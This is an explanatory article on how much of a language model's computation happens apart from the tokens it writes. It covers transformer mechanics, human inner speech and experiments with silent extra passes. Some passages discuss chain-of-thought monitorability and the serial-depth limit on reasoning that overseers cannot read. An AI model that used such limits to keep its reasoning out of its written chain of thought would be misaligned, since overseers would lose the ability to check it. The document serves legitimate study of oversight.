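# Internal processing in language models that is not tied to producing output

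## What does it mean for a model's processing to be tied to its output?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to produce an answer, an essay or a computer program. Each round takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, but the user sees only the resulting piece of text. Researchers ask how much of this arithmetic helps predict the next piece and how much does something else.

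A person can think about a problem for an hour without speaking or writing a word. A language model has no equivalent of that hour, because it computes only when it processes text. Its developers also shaped it largely by how well it predicted text. The idea that nothing goes on inside a model except preparation of the next word, which these facts seem to support, combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Separating them requires some knowledge of how the model works.

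### One forward pass

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. An algorithm first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. The transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vector at each position in the text then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, has 96 layers. One run of the layers over one token position is called a forward pass.

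Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. A result stays in the stream for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. The stream has a lot of room for such results, because in large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and the embeddings and the final readout mostly occupy a small fraction of them. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" to the older name, "embedding", partly because they believed that some of the stream's space is often used for tokens other than the one at its own position.

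A layer has two parts. The feedforward part works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions, and it is the only part of the network that does. At position i, an attention head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including i. The comparison yields weights A_ij that add up to 1. The head then collects a value vector v_j from each of those positions in proportion to its weight,

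r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

and adds a transformed copy of r_i to the stream at position i. To see what attention contributes, Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers at all. Such a model can predict only from the present token. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and it can learn nothing that depends on an earlier word.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix W_U to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

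Developers train the network by running it over existing text and comparing its prediction at each position with the token that actually came next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure then makes small changes to the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) to reduce the total loss.

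### Most of the work on a prompt emits nothing

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens to a model with 96 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000. The network runs every layer at every position, for a total of 96,000 layer applications. If the software also applies the unembedding matrix at every position, it gets 50 million scores. It needs only the 50,000 scores at the last position, which predict the token after the prompt. The software discards the predictions at the other 999 positions because they are for tokens already in the prompt. For example, at position 400 the model predicts token 401.

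The company Hugging Face maintains a widely used library for running transformers. A change to the library's code, titled *Reducing memory usage*, removed "useless logits computation" for two families of models, Llama and Mistral (logits are the scores before the softmax). This kind of change doesn't affect the models' answers, because nothing else in the network uses those scores. Whatever the top layer adds to the stream at the first 999 positions is also unused, because there is no higher layer to use it.

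Those positions still matter because attention carries information from them to later positions. According to Hugging Face's *Caching* documentation, predicting the 1,000th token requires information from the previous 999. Recomputing all of that for every new token would be very slow, so the software stores the keys and values from each layer at each position in a key-value cache. When the model generates a new token, the network runs at only one new position. It compares that position's query with the stored keys, draws on the stored values, and adds the position's own key and value to the cache.

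As Hugging Face explains, the cache works because a position's vectors never change once the network has processed that position. The network therefore cannot go back and revise its representation of earlier text. If token 900 reveals that an earlier sentence was a joke, the vectors at that sentence stay the same, and the network can use the new information only at position 900 or later.

At most positions in a prompt, the model's prediction goes unused, so the computation there can affect the output only through the key-value cache. The model processes the prompt with the same weights it learned in training, when the prediction at every position counted toward the loss.

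### The depth limit

Within a pass, information can move from a layer to those above it, and attention can carry it from a position to later ones, but it cannot move to lower layers. In a 96-layer model, for example, what layer 60 writes at position 400 is available to layers 61 to 96 at that position and every later one, but not to layers 1 to 60 at any position.

Information from a transformer's later layers can return to the first layer only through the text the model writes. When the model emits a token, that token enters the first layer as a new embedding, and every layer can then work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base an argument about AI safety on this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They point out that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes as tokens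 before its answer. This route carries little information, because a choice among 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits, whereas the vector that produced it holds hundreds or thousands of numbers.

A model asked for the capital of the country where a novelist was born has to find the country before it can look up the capital. If a 96-layer model identifies the country at layer 40, it has 56 layers left to find the capital. If it identifies the country only at layer 96, it has none left and has to guess, or write the country's name and continue from there.

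*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by counting elementary operations instead of layers, which are a crude measure because "layer" has no exact definition. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each dependent on the one before, between one human-readable point and the next. The measure assumes that the computation is arranged to make this chain as short as possible, and operations that can run in parallel do not lengthen it. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds, because pairs can be added simultaneously, then the resulting sums can be paired and added, and so on.

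For the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined, which has a billion parameters, they obtained an upper bound of 4370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At 32,768 tokens, the second term is 120 and the total is 4,490. A longer prompt therefore lets this model do far more computation in parallel but almost no more in series. Generating text does add serial computation, because each new token requires another pass through the model's layers. The bound for the largest Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, is 11,662. These figures are the most the architecture permits, and a trained model may use much less.

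Some problems probably require many steps in series. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, there are problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time but that no shallow computation of reasonable size can solve. One example is planning in a formal model of decisions under uncertainty. The argument does not apply to easy tasks, and which tasks count as easy can change as models improve.

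Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated a measure closely related to this limit for open-weight models, whose designs are public. It closely tracked the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. The large departures come from designs that run the same layers repeatedly or pass vectors back to the bottom layer in place of tokens. Developers of closed models do not publish enough for outsiders to check. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may reuse its layers in a loop, and they also cite the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They consider it possible that Astra is still two or three times deeper than the models just before it, which would leave more room for unwritten steps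 but would still limit them.

### Three senses of "tied"

With the mechanism in view, the claim that a model's processing is tied to its output turns out to have three meanings.

- **Tied in time** describes computation that runs only when the model reads or writes a token. A chatbot that has finished its reply computes nothing more in that conversation until the next message arrives, whether the user takes a minute or a week.
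- **Tied by training** describes computation that training shaped only through its effect on scored tokens. A network comes to register that a text is in French because doing so lowered the penalty on French text.
- **Tied in function** describes a representation whose effect is on the token the model is producing now. The pattern that raises the score of "Paris" just before the model writes "Paris" is an example.

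An ordinary transformer's processing is tied in time, by design, to the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) note in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that these models also spend a fixed amount of processing on each token, so a hard word gets no more layers than an easy one. But much of this processing can come before any output, since a model given a prompt of 1,000 tokens processes all of them before it writes its first.

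A model trained only to predict tokens can still contain processing that isn't about the token it is predicting, though people often assume otherwise. In a small example, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random numbers. The correct output at each position was usually either the number at that position, unchanged, or the sum of a sine function applied to each of the ten numbers before it. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, so it can only help at one of the next ten positions.

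The trained networks computed the sine of the present number even though the present output did not need it. Wu and colleagues could read the sine from the vector after the first layer, and they found that the output step then discarded it. In one version of the task, only one position in a hundred called for the sum of sines, so about nine times in ten no output would ever need the sine just computed. The only training signal was the error in the outputs, so the networks learned to compute the sine entirely because of output, even though it has no effect on the present one. They learned this because the penalty at a later position also adjusts the computation at earlier positions.

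In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers. The researchers then used a method that lists the words an internal vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In the middle layers, the list included "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done", none of which appear in the request or the reply. In the last few layers, the next number dominated the list. This suggests that while the model was producing a "3", much of what it represented was about something else, though the list does not establish what the vectors do in the network.

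### Hidden reasoning is still written

Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. Developers also decide whether users can read it, so a user may see only a pause and a notice that the model is thinking. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show the chain of thought, since users could then report problems. They made no recommendation either way, because publicity might push companies to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less informative to overseers.

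A hidden chain of thought is output in every mechanical respect. The unembedding matrix scores the vocabulary, and the software picks a token and feeds it back into the model as input. Like visible text, the hidden chain of thought lets the model get past the depth limit of a single forward pass, and the developer can keep a record of it. Only its treatment in training differs somewhat. In the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, developers typically reward the final answer, so the chain of thought affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

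Some of a model's computation is never written as text, even in a hidden scratchpad. A model asked to multiply two large numbers may write the partial products in a scratchpad that the user cannot open, and anyone with access to it can check them. If the model gives the product straight away, any partial products exist only as vectors in the residual stream and the cache, and finding them takes special methods. Both kinds of processing happen together, since each token of a chain of thought needs its own forward pass. In a model with 96 layers, producing 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning takes 96,000 applications of a layer, but the developer's log contains only the tokens.

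## How do people think without producing words, and what do models lack?

Some people who lose most of their language to a stroke can still reason. This condition is called aphasia, and its severe forms leave a person unable to put thoughts into words or understand what others say. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) reviewed studies of such patients in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some patients who had severe trouble with both vocabulary and grammar could still do arithmetic, solve logical problems, make plans, reason about cause and effect, infer what another person believed and find their way around.

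The researchers who ran these studies checked that the damage affected language itself, not just hearing or the ability to move the mouth. Other patients lose some of their reasoning along with their language. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute this to the two areas lying close together in the brain, where one injury can reach both. But even a few patients who keep their reasoning are enough to show that an adult can do these tasks without usable language.

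### Brain imaging and its critics

Brain scans of healthy people agree with the evidence from patients. Researchers first locate each volunteer's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They do this by comparing the brain's response to language with its response to something that looks or sounds similar but means nothing, such as a list of invented words. They then measure activity in those areas while the same volunteer does other tasks.

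The brain's language network is active when people understand or produce sentences, whether spoken, written or signed. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, it is largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, working-memory tasks, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds. Those tasks rely on other parts of the brain, including one network that responds to many kinds of demanding problems, such as mathematics, and another that responds when people reason about what someone else thinks.

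Language can also be largely intact when reasoning is impaired. People with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome have varying degrees of intellectual disability, yet their grasp of word meanings and sentence structure is close to typical. Some people with brain damage speak fluently but have trouble solving problems.

Language may still play a role in learning to think. Some deaf children have hardly any language for years because they cannot hear speech and their parents do not sign. They can still learn mathematics and reason through chains of cause and effect, but some aspects of their reasoning develop late. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that lacking language harms these children, because language is a major source of information about the world. They also leave open the possibility that some kind of thinking uses the language network.

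Some linguists reject the conclusion. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replied that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, so his argument bears more on the purpose of language than on whether a patient without it can do arithmetic. A different criticism of the method is that if the brain handled language in many places outside the language network, low activity in that network would not mean that the person wasn't using language. Fedorenko has answered one such critique, *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*. The patients are an important check on this criticism because their language fails when they try to use it, wherever the brain processes it.

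### The voice in the head

People often use language silently. *Inner Speech* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes inner speech as something mental that occurs in a natural language such as English, or represents its words, and that a person can often observe by introspection. Philosophers disagree about whether it is speech.

On one view, people using inner speech are speaking silently. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that young children talk to themselves aloud and gradually learn to do the same kind of thing silently. People also seem to ask questions and make assertions in their heads, which they couldn't do without speaking. Finally, imagining a remark seems to differ from making one silently, just as an actor represents someone's speech when reciting a script but speaks for themselves when chatting backstage.

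The rival view is that inner speech is a mental image of speech. An image of the sound of "grass is green" is not an utterance of that sentence, just as an image of a duck is not a duck. This view easily explains why people can discover that "blood" and "mud" rhyme by going over the words silently. The linguist Ray Jackendoff takes the view furthest, arguing that the inner voice consists only of sounds and that the thought that gives them meaning occurs unconsciously in another form.

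If Jackendoff is right, the inner voice makes people aware of thinking that happened elsewhere. The philosopher Keith Frankish gives it a larger role in thinking. In his example, someone invited to a party with colleagues silently asks, "What will it be like?" The question prompts memories of earlier parties and the prediction that Henry, an annoying colleague, will be there. Silently saying "Henry will probably be there" then prompts a judgement about whether the evening is worth it. The sentences break the problem into pieces that automatic processes can handle.

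A model's chain of thought helps it reason much as sentences help people. But the patients with aphasia can solve logical and causal problems without sentences, while a model that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow has to write some of them out.

### Catching thoughts at random moments

Asking people how they usually think is a poor way to find out. In Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt says that almost everybody believes they have inner speech all the time. He uses a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling, which involves asking people about randomly chosen moments to try to establish what they were experiencing. He says the share of a person's experience that includes inner speaking can be anything from zero to 100%.

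*The phenomena of inner experience* (Heavey and Hurlburt, 2008) used the method to sample 10 moments from each of 30 participants. Five kinds of experience each occurred in roughly a quarter of the moments or more: inner speech, mental pictures, feelings, attention to some sensation, and what the paper calls unsymbolized thinking. One moment could contain several of these.

Unsymbolized thinking is the important kind here. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) define it as the experience of an explicit, definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. For instance, someone might wonder whether a friend will arrive by car or by train, and know clearly that this is the question, without any accompanying words or picture. Hurlburt and Akhter estimate that unsymbolized thinking occurs in about a quarter of waking moments.

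Even reading involves less inner speech than one might expect. In *Pristine Inner Experience While Silent Reading*, Brouwers, Heavey and colleagues (2018) sampled the experience of 16 college students as they read short stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway. The students frequently had visual imagery, but a voice narrated the text in only about 3% of samples.

These numbers are uncertain. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) compared the method behind them with questionnaires, which ask, for example, how often a person hears an inner voice when reading. The questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high. Hurlburt and colleagues call the two sets of estimates irreconcilable and advise caution about questionnaires. But their own method also relies on what people report, and no independent measure can show which estimates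 are right.

People who report thinking without words might still be using words without noticing. Some philosophers propose that an unsymbolized thought is an inner sentence that a person abandons after settling what to say but before choosing the sounds. Others count any thought that substantially engages the speech system as inner speech, whether or not it is conscious. Hurlburt's sampling can't show which account is right. The imaging results are better evidence that people can think with little help from language, though they come from set tasks in a scanner, not from the passing thoughts that Hurlburt collects.

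### Activity without a task

Much of human thinking is not about the task at hand. In a study published in 2010, the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert asked 2,250 adults, through their phones and at random moments, what they were doing and what they were thinking about. In 46.9% of the samples, people were thinking about something other than what they were doing. The share was at least 30% for every activity except sex. The participants were answering a direct question, so the doubts about questionnaires apply to these results too.

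The default mode network is a set of brain regions that becomes more active when a person stops concentrating on a task, and neuroscientists associate it with daydreaming. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) points out in *LLM Daydreaming* that its discovery was surprising, since there was no obvious reason for the brain to have such a network instead of going quiet, and that neuroscientists took a long time to accept it.

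A language model has no counterpart to this activity, because it computes nothing between calls. Developers can partly change that with software that calls the model on a timer. The model then computes while no user is waiting, but only by reading and writing more tokens.

The brain is full of loops, in which areas send signals back to the areas they receive signals from, so a thought can keep developing without new input or outward action. An ordinary transformer loops only by taking each token it writes as part of its next input.

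Experience permanently changes a person's brain, but it normally doesn't change a deployed model's weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in the current conversation. When the conversation ends, the model loses access to what was in it unless other software has saved the text.

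People can also choose when to speak, and may think a matter through and decide to say nothing. A model that is generating text produces a token with every pass. It can delay its answer by writing reasoning first, and it can end its turn, but it cannot spend another pass on the problem without writing something. It also makes passes over the prompt without writing anything, but it cannot choose how many, because the prompt's length fixes the number.

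### The day-dreaming loop

Gwern thinks that the lack of background thinking may make models less original. He was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why language models that know so much had apparently never produced a major unexpected insight. That judgement was about the models of 2025 and may not apply to current ones. Gwern offers two possible reasons. Models cannot learn from experience once training stops, and they do not keep thinking between requests, whereas people often have their best ideas after putting a problem aside.

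He suggests that the brain may be constantly searching through combinations of things it knows, and he describes how software could do the same with a language model:

1. The software picks two items at random from a large store of facts.
2. It prompts a model to look for a connection that is not obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction, or a solution in one field to a problem in the other.
3. A second prompt has a model act as critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
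4. Ideas that score well go into the store, where later rounds can combine them with other items. Developers can also train the model on them.

The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to have, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to invent. It is also hard to run out of pairs to try, because 1,000 facts form 499,500 pairs and one new idea adds another 1,000. Gwern thinks pairs are enough because a useful pair becomes a single item that can then combine with a third.

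He presents this as an illustration and says he does not know how the brain does it. Much of his evidence about people comes from watching his own mind. For example, he noticed that stray ideas stop when he is working hard and surge when he takes a break. This is consistent with concentration crowding out a background process, but it is one person's introspection, and Hurlburt's work gives reason to doubt such evidence.

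Gwern himself raises the first practical objection, which is cost. Almost all pairs produce nothing useful. He guesses, based on humans, that each unit of requested work would need at most about 20 units of background work, and few users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. Restricting the search to the user's own subject would be cheaper, but the valuable connections may be the remote ones. He expects companies to run the loop to produce training data for smaller, cheaper models instead.

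Gwern's other worry is that a search over millions of ideas will find both good ideas and bad ones that the critic wrongly accepts. The loop stores both and uses them to generate further ideas, so errors can build on one another. He calls the process dangerously self-adversarial and asks whether an outside check should come before anything is saved. He reports no experiment, so it is unknown how often the loop would find something worthwhile.

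The loop is a smaller step toward a model that thinks without output than it seems. Its work no longer depends on a user's request, but the generator and the critic both write ordinary text, and every step still reads or writes a token. The work therefore remains tied to output in time, as well as by training and in function.

### Computing before the question arrives

A less ambitious form of background work has been through experiments. Often a model already has most of what it needs before the user asks anything, such as a long document or the code of a program. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had models use the waiting time. Ordinarily a model receives a context c and a question q together and reasons its way to an answer a with some budget of tokens B:

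T_B(q, c) → a.

In their method, a prompt first asks the model to draw inferences from the context alone and to rewrite it in a more useful form, c′. When the question comes, the model answers from c′ with a much smaller budget b:

S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a.

One test problem shows how a model could benefit from thinking before it receives a question. Two players take turns removing either one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From the rules alone, a model can work out that the player to move loses whenever the number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five. When it is later asked how many starting piles of up to 2,024 counters let the second player force a win, it only has to count them.

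Lin and colleagues made such problems by splitting existing mathematics questions into a context and a query. Models that processed the context before seeing the query reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens when answering. More processing beforehand raised accuracy by up to 13% on one problem set and 18% on the other. With ten questions about the same context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that a token written while the user waits costs ten times as much as one written earlier.

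The benefit of preparing notes in advance depends on guessing what the user will ask. Lin and colleagues measured each question's predictability by the probability another language model gave it after reading the context, and the benefit was largest for the most predictable questions. OpenAI's o1 gained little from the notes. When models could reason at length while answering, starting from scratch worked slightly better on one set of problems, possibly because the notes contained distracting material.

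A person does something similar when they read a report on the train and think about what their boss will ask. But the model prepares by writing notes that anyone can read. This separates the computation from the reply but leaves all three ties in place.

### Turning experience into weights

Behrouz and colleagues address the amnesia with a system that alternates between taking in text and "sleep", during which it changes its own weights. In the first stage of sleep, the model activates spare parameters in a slow-changing part of the network and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing parts have learned. Using new parameters is meant to protect what the old ones already store. In the second, which they call dreaming, the model writes practice material about its new knowledge and trains on it, with reinforcement learning to favour material that helps.

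They tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that it had studied but could no longer see:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no access to the passage | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep system | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Full sleep system without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

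Dreaming accounts for most of the gain. SEAL, which also has a model write its own training material, scores only two or three points lower, so the consolidation stage seems to help only modestly on this test. Consolidation may matter more when a model has to learn several things in succession. In another experiment, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on examples in its prompt lost most of its gains, while the version with the most consolidation stages kept nearly all of its gains.

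Here, unlike in the amnesia comparison, the model does change with experience, because training continues after deployment, partly on examples that the model wrote. But its processing is still tied to producing output, since the dreams are text and training scores the model on text.

### Extra passes with no token to produce

Two further papers, both led by Sangyun Lee, come closer to silent processing. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, worked with models that combine attention with a second kind of memory called fast weights. The fast weights form a matrix S of fixed size, which the network updates as it reads:

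S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

Here k_t and v_t are a key and a value like those in attention, α_t sets how much of the old memory is kept, and β_t sets how strongly the new item is added. A later query q_t retrieves S_t q_t. Unlike the model's ordinary weights, S starts from zero with each new text, so it holds only information from the current text.

When its window of recent text is full, the model stops taking in new text. It runs its layers over the window N times, updating S on each pass, and then clears the key-value cache. After that, it must answer using only S and any text that follows, with one forward pass per token and no chain of thought.

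In one test, the model read four strings of 24 zeros and ones, each removed from the cache before the next arrived. It then had to give the first digit of each string after 32 rounds of a fixed rule for changing the digits. This rule has no known general shortcut, so the model mostly has to work out the rounds in order. With a single pass, it got all four digits right about 10% of the time, not far above chance. Its success rate rose to about 20% with two passes and more than 30% with three or four.

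The method also helped a pretrained model, Ouro, with arithmetic word problems too long for its window. On problems with six operations, accuracy rose from 41.9% with one pass to 61.5% with four. With eight operations, it rose from 21.0% to 27.2%. In this test, the question came before the rest of the problem, so the model could use it to pick out relevant information as it processed the text.

During the repeated passes, the model takes in no new token and writes none, so its processing is less tied to when it produces output. The processing is also less tied to output in function, because the passes serve only to improve S for later use, and the software discards everything else they compute. But training still shapes the passes entirely through the errors in the answers that follow.

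Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, brought the idea to standard transformers, with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Their models keep the whole text in the cache. After every 256 tokens, the network goes back over those tokens N − 1 more times and revises the stored keys and values:

K ← (1 − α) K_new + α K.

The network learns to set the gate α, which determines how much of each old entry to keep. The extra passes let earlier positions in a 256-token block attend to later ones, so this model, unlike an ordinary transformer, can revise its record of earlier text using later text in the same block.

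During training, the next-token loss applies only to the first pass over each block. The later passes cannot affect any prediction in that block, so they can reduce the loss only by helping the model predict the text that follows.

The extra passes helped. On computer code from projects begun in 2025, after the training data was collected, the model with N = 2 predicted as well as the ordinary model while using 2.10 times less preceding text, and the model with N = 4 did so with 2.39 times less. The advantage was greatest just after each round of extra passes and then shrank, so Lee and colleagues suspected that the network was preparing for the next tokens. In the first block, before any sleep, these models did worse than the ordinary one.

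Generating text after a very long prompt was only 2.6% slower for N = 2 and 7.6% slower for N = 4, but reading the prompt takes about N times as long and training needs about N times the computation. The comparison gave every model the same number of training tokens, so the models that slept used much more computation. An ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation might close some of the gap.

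The researchers also trained a model that used its extra passes both to predict the current token and to prepare the cache. It did better than the sleeping model at most positions but generated text much more slowly, and the sleeping model overtook it far enough into the text. The researchers hypothesize that the two jobs interfere with each other, and that passes with nothing to predict can be used entirely to prepare for much later text. Even so, the sleeping model learned what to do in its extra passes only from the next-token loss on later text, so the function of those passes was still tied to producing output.

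## How do the training histories of people and language models differ?

The sleeping models learned to use their silent passes through training that reduced their errors in predicting text. Ordinary language models learn almost everything they compute in a similar way, but developers train them in several stages and score something different at each stage.

### Pretraining scores every token

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most text. It adds up the next-token loss at every position in existing documents:

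L = −Σ_t log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t).

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a document after the first, so a 1,000-token document gives 999 predictions to score. Whatever the model predicts, its next input is the real token from the document. It therefore goes through pretraining without writing anything, like a reader who guesses each word before seeing it.

Text often records the results of thinking but not the thinking itself. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. The transcript goes straight from the question to the answer, so a model predicting the answer has to arrive at the result of the professor's thinking without a pause in the text to do so. The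 supplement concludes that a model able to predict a novel answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This conclusion applies only to models that can predict such answers. A low average loss is much weaker evidence of such reasoning, because most tokens in a transcript are easier to predict than the physics.

### Fine-tuning usually leaves the user's words unscored

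A pretrained model continues text, which does not yet make it a useful assistant. Developers next fine-tune it on example dialogues. The model still predicts the next token, but developers usually multiply each term of the loss by a mask:

L = −Σ_t m_{t+1} log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t).

The mask m is 1 for tokens the assistant wrote and 0 for the rest. If a question has 200 tokens and the answer has 50, only 50 predictions count toward the loss. Some training recipes score the whole dialogue instead.

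During fine-tuning, the loss covers only the assistant's reply, so predicting the user's next word no longer lowers it. Training on errors in the reply still changes how the network processes the user's message, because the reply draws on that message through attention. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the network to process the user's words only in ways that help it predict the reply, which may be why the assistant's reactions can appear inside a model while it is still reading the user's message. The network also keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, when the loss covered everyone's words.

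### Reinforcement learning scores the outcome

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward says how good each one is. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A simple version of the update to the weights θ is

Δθ ∝ (R − b) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the prompt, y_t is a token the model wrote, R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts. The gradient ∇_θ gives the change in the weights that would make that token more likely.

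Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The update makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. A mistaken step in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. These errors in credit tend to average out over many problems, and some methods assign credit more finely.

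Here, a token can get credit for leading to a good answer even if it is a poor guess at what a person would have written, since no document supplies the correct next token. The supplement calls this steering, as opposed to prediction. For example, a chatbot can predict the swear word at the end of a dirty joke, but its training often makes it choose another punchline. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were trained only to predict.

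The weights still change only through the probabilities of tokens the model wrote. If a computation never affects the probability of a scored token, these stages can strengthen it only by accident.

### People could think before they could write

Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction long before writing appeared about 5,000 years ago. Each child also perceives and acts for about a year before saying a first word, and for several years before writing one. Some abstract thought comes very early. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which infants as young as seven months learned patterns such as ABA and ABB and could apply them to new items.

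People learn from whether their expectations match what they perceive, from the rewards or pain their actions bring, and from practice. Children have thoughts before they learn to write them down.

A language model learns in roughly the reverse order. It first learns to predict finished text, and developers later train it to reason at length before it answers. The reversal isn't complete, since the pretraining text includes worked solutions and other written reasoning. But the model never goes through a period of thinking and acting without text.

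### Alexander's argument about levels

These differences do not settle what kind of processing either history produces. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with what that process made. He compares people and models at four levels:

| Level | People | Language models |
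|---|---|---|
| Outer selection | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Learning | Predicting what the senses will report next | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world and ways of reasoning about it | Probably also a model of the world |
| Physical or numerical detail | Patterns of brain activity shaped like a doughnut, which help track location | Helical curves in six dimensions, which help track position in a line of text |

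The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution supplied ways of learning instead. Alexander thinks the most powerful is predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and changes its connections to reduce the errors. Someone facing a tiger can best predict what they will see and feel next if they know how tigers behave, for instance that tigers pounce. The brain therefore learns about tigers, even though the learning process only corrects predictions.

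Evolution favoured brains that led to reproduction, but a person working on a mathematics problem is thinking about mathematics, not about having children. A monk can even use his brain to choose celibacy. Alexander concludes that training a model to predict the next token likewise does not mean that its internal processing consists of thoughts about the next token.

His example from inside a model comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already in the line. It represents the count on a helical curve in about six dimensions, because a separate dimension for every count would use too much space and a single dimension would be too imprecise. It then compares the count with the line's expected length by rotating one curve against another. Nobody designed this mechanism, and it does not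 resemble a table of which token tends to follow which.

The example shows that predicting a token can take elaborate computation. It does not show computation about anything other than the next token, because the line break is what the model has to predict. In the terms used here, Alexander argues that processing can be tied to output by training without being tied to it in function. Wu and colleagues' sine experiment is better evidence for that, because the network computed something that it did not use for its current output.

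### Where the comparison breaks down

A person's sensory predictions are not actions. Someone can expect a friend to say something foolish without saying it themselves, and their brain can still learn from the error if the prediction is wrong. A language model uses the same readout to predict text and to write it. During pretraining, its predictions resemble a person's expectations because no text is generated from them. When software later picks tokens from these predictions, they determine what the model writes.

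Brains also have learning signals that do not come from behaviour. In the usual versions of predictive coding, each level of the brain predicts activity at the level below, and the errors adjust the connections between them. One brain area can therefore learn from failing to predict another, whatever the person says or does. Neurons that release dopamine also respond to the difference between expected and actual reward, and this response seems to guide learning. People can also learn from a thought they reject. For example, a writer may think of a sentence, notice that it is wrong and drop it without anyone else scoring it. By contrast, the middle layers of a transformer have no targets of their own in standard training.

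Alexander points out in reply that evolution also selects on what organisms do, not directly on what they think. It produced brains with internal learning signals because those brains' behaviour helped organisms survive and reproduce. So a process that rewards only behaviour can produce a great deal of thinking that isn't about the reward.

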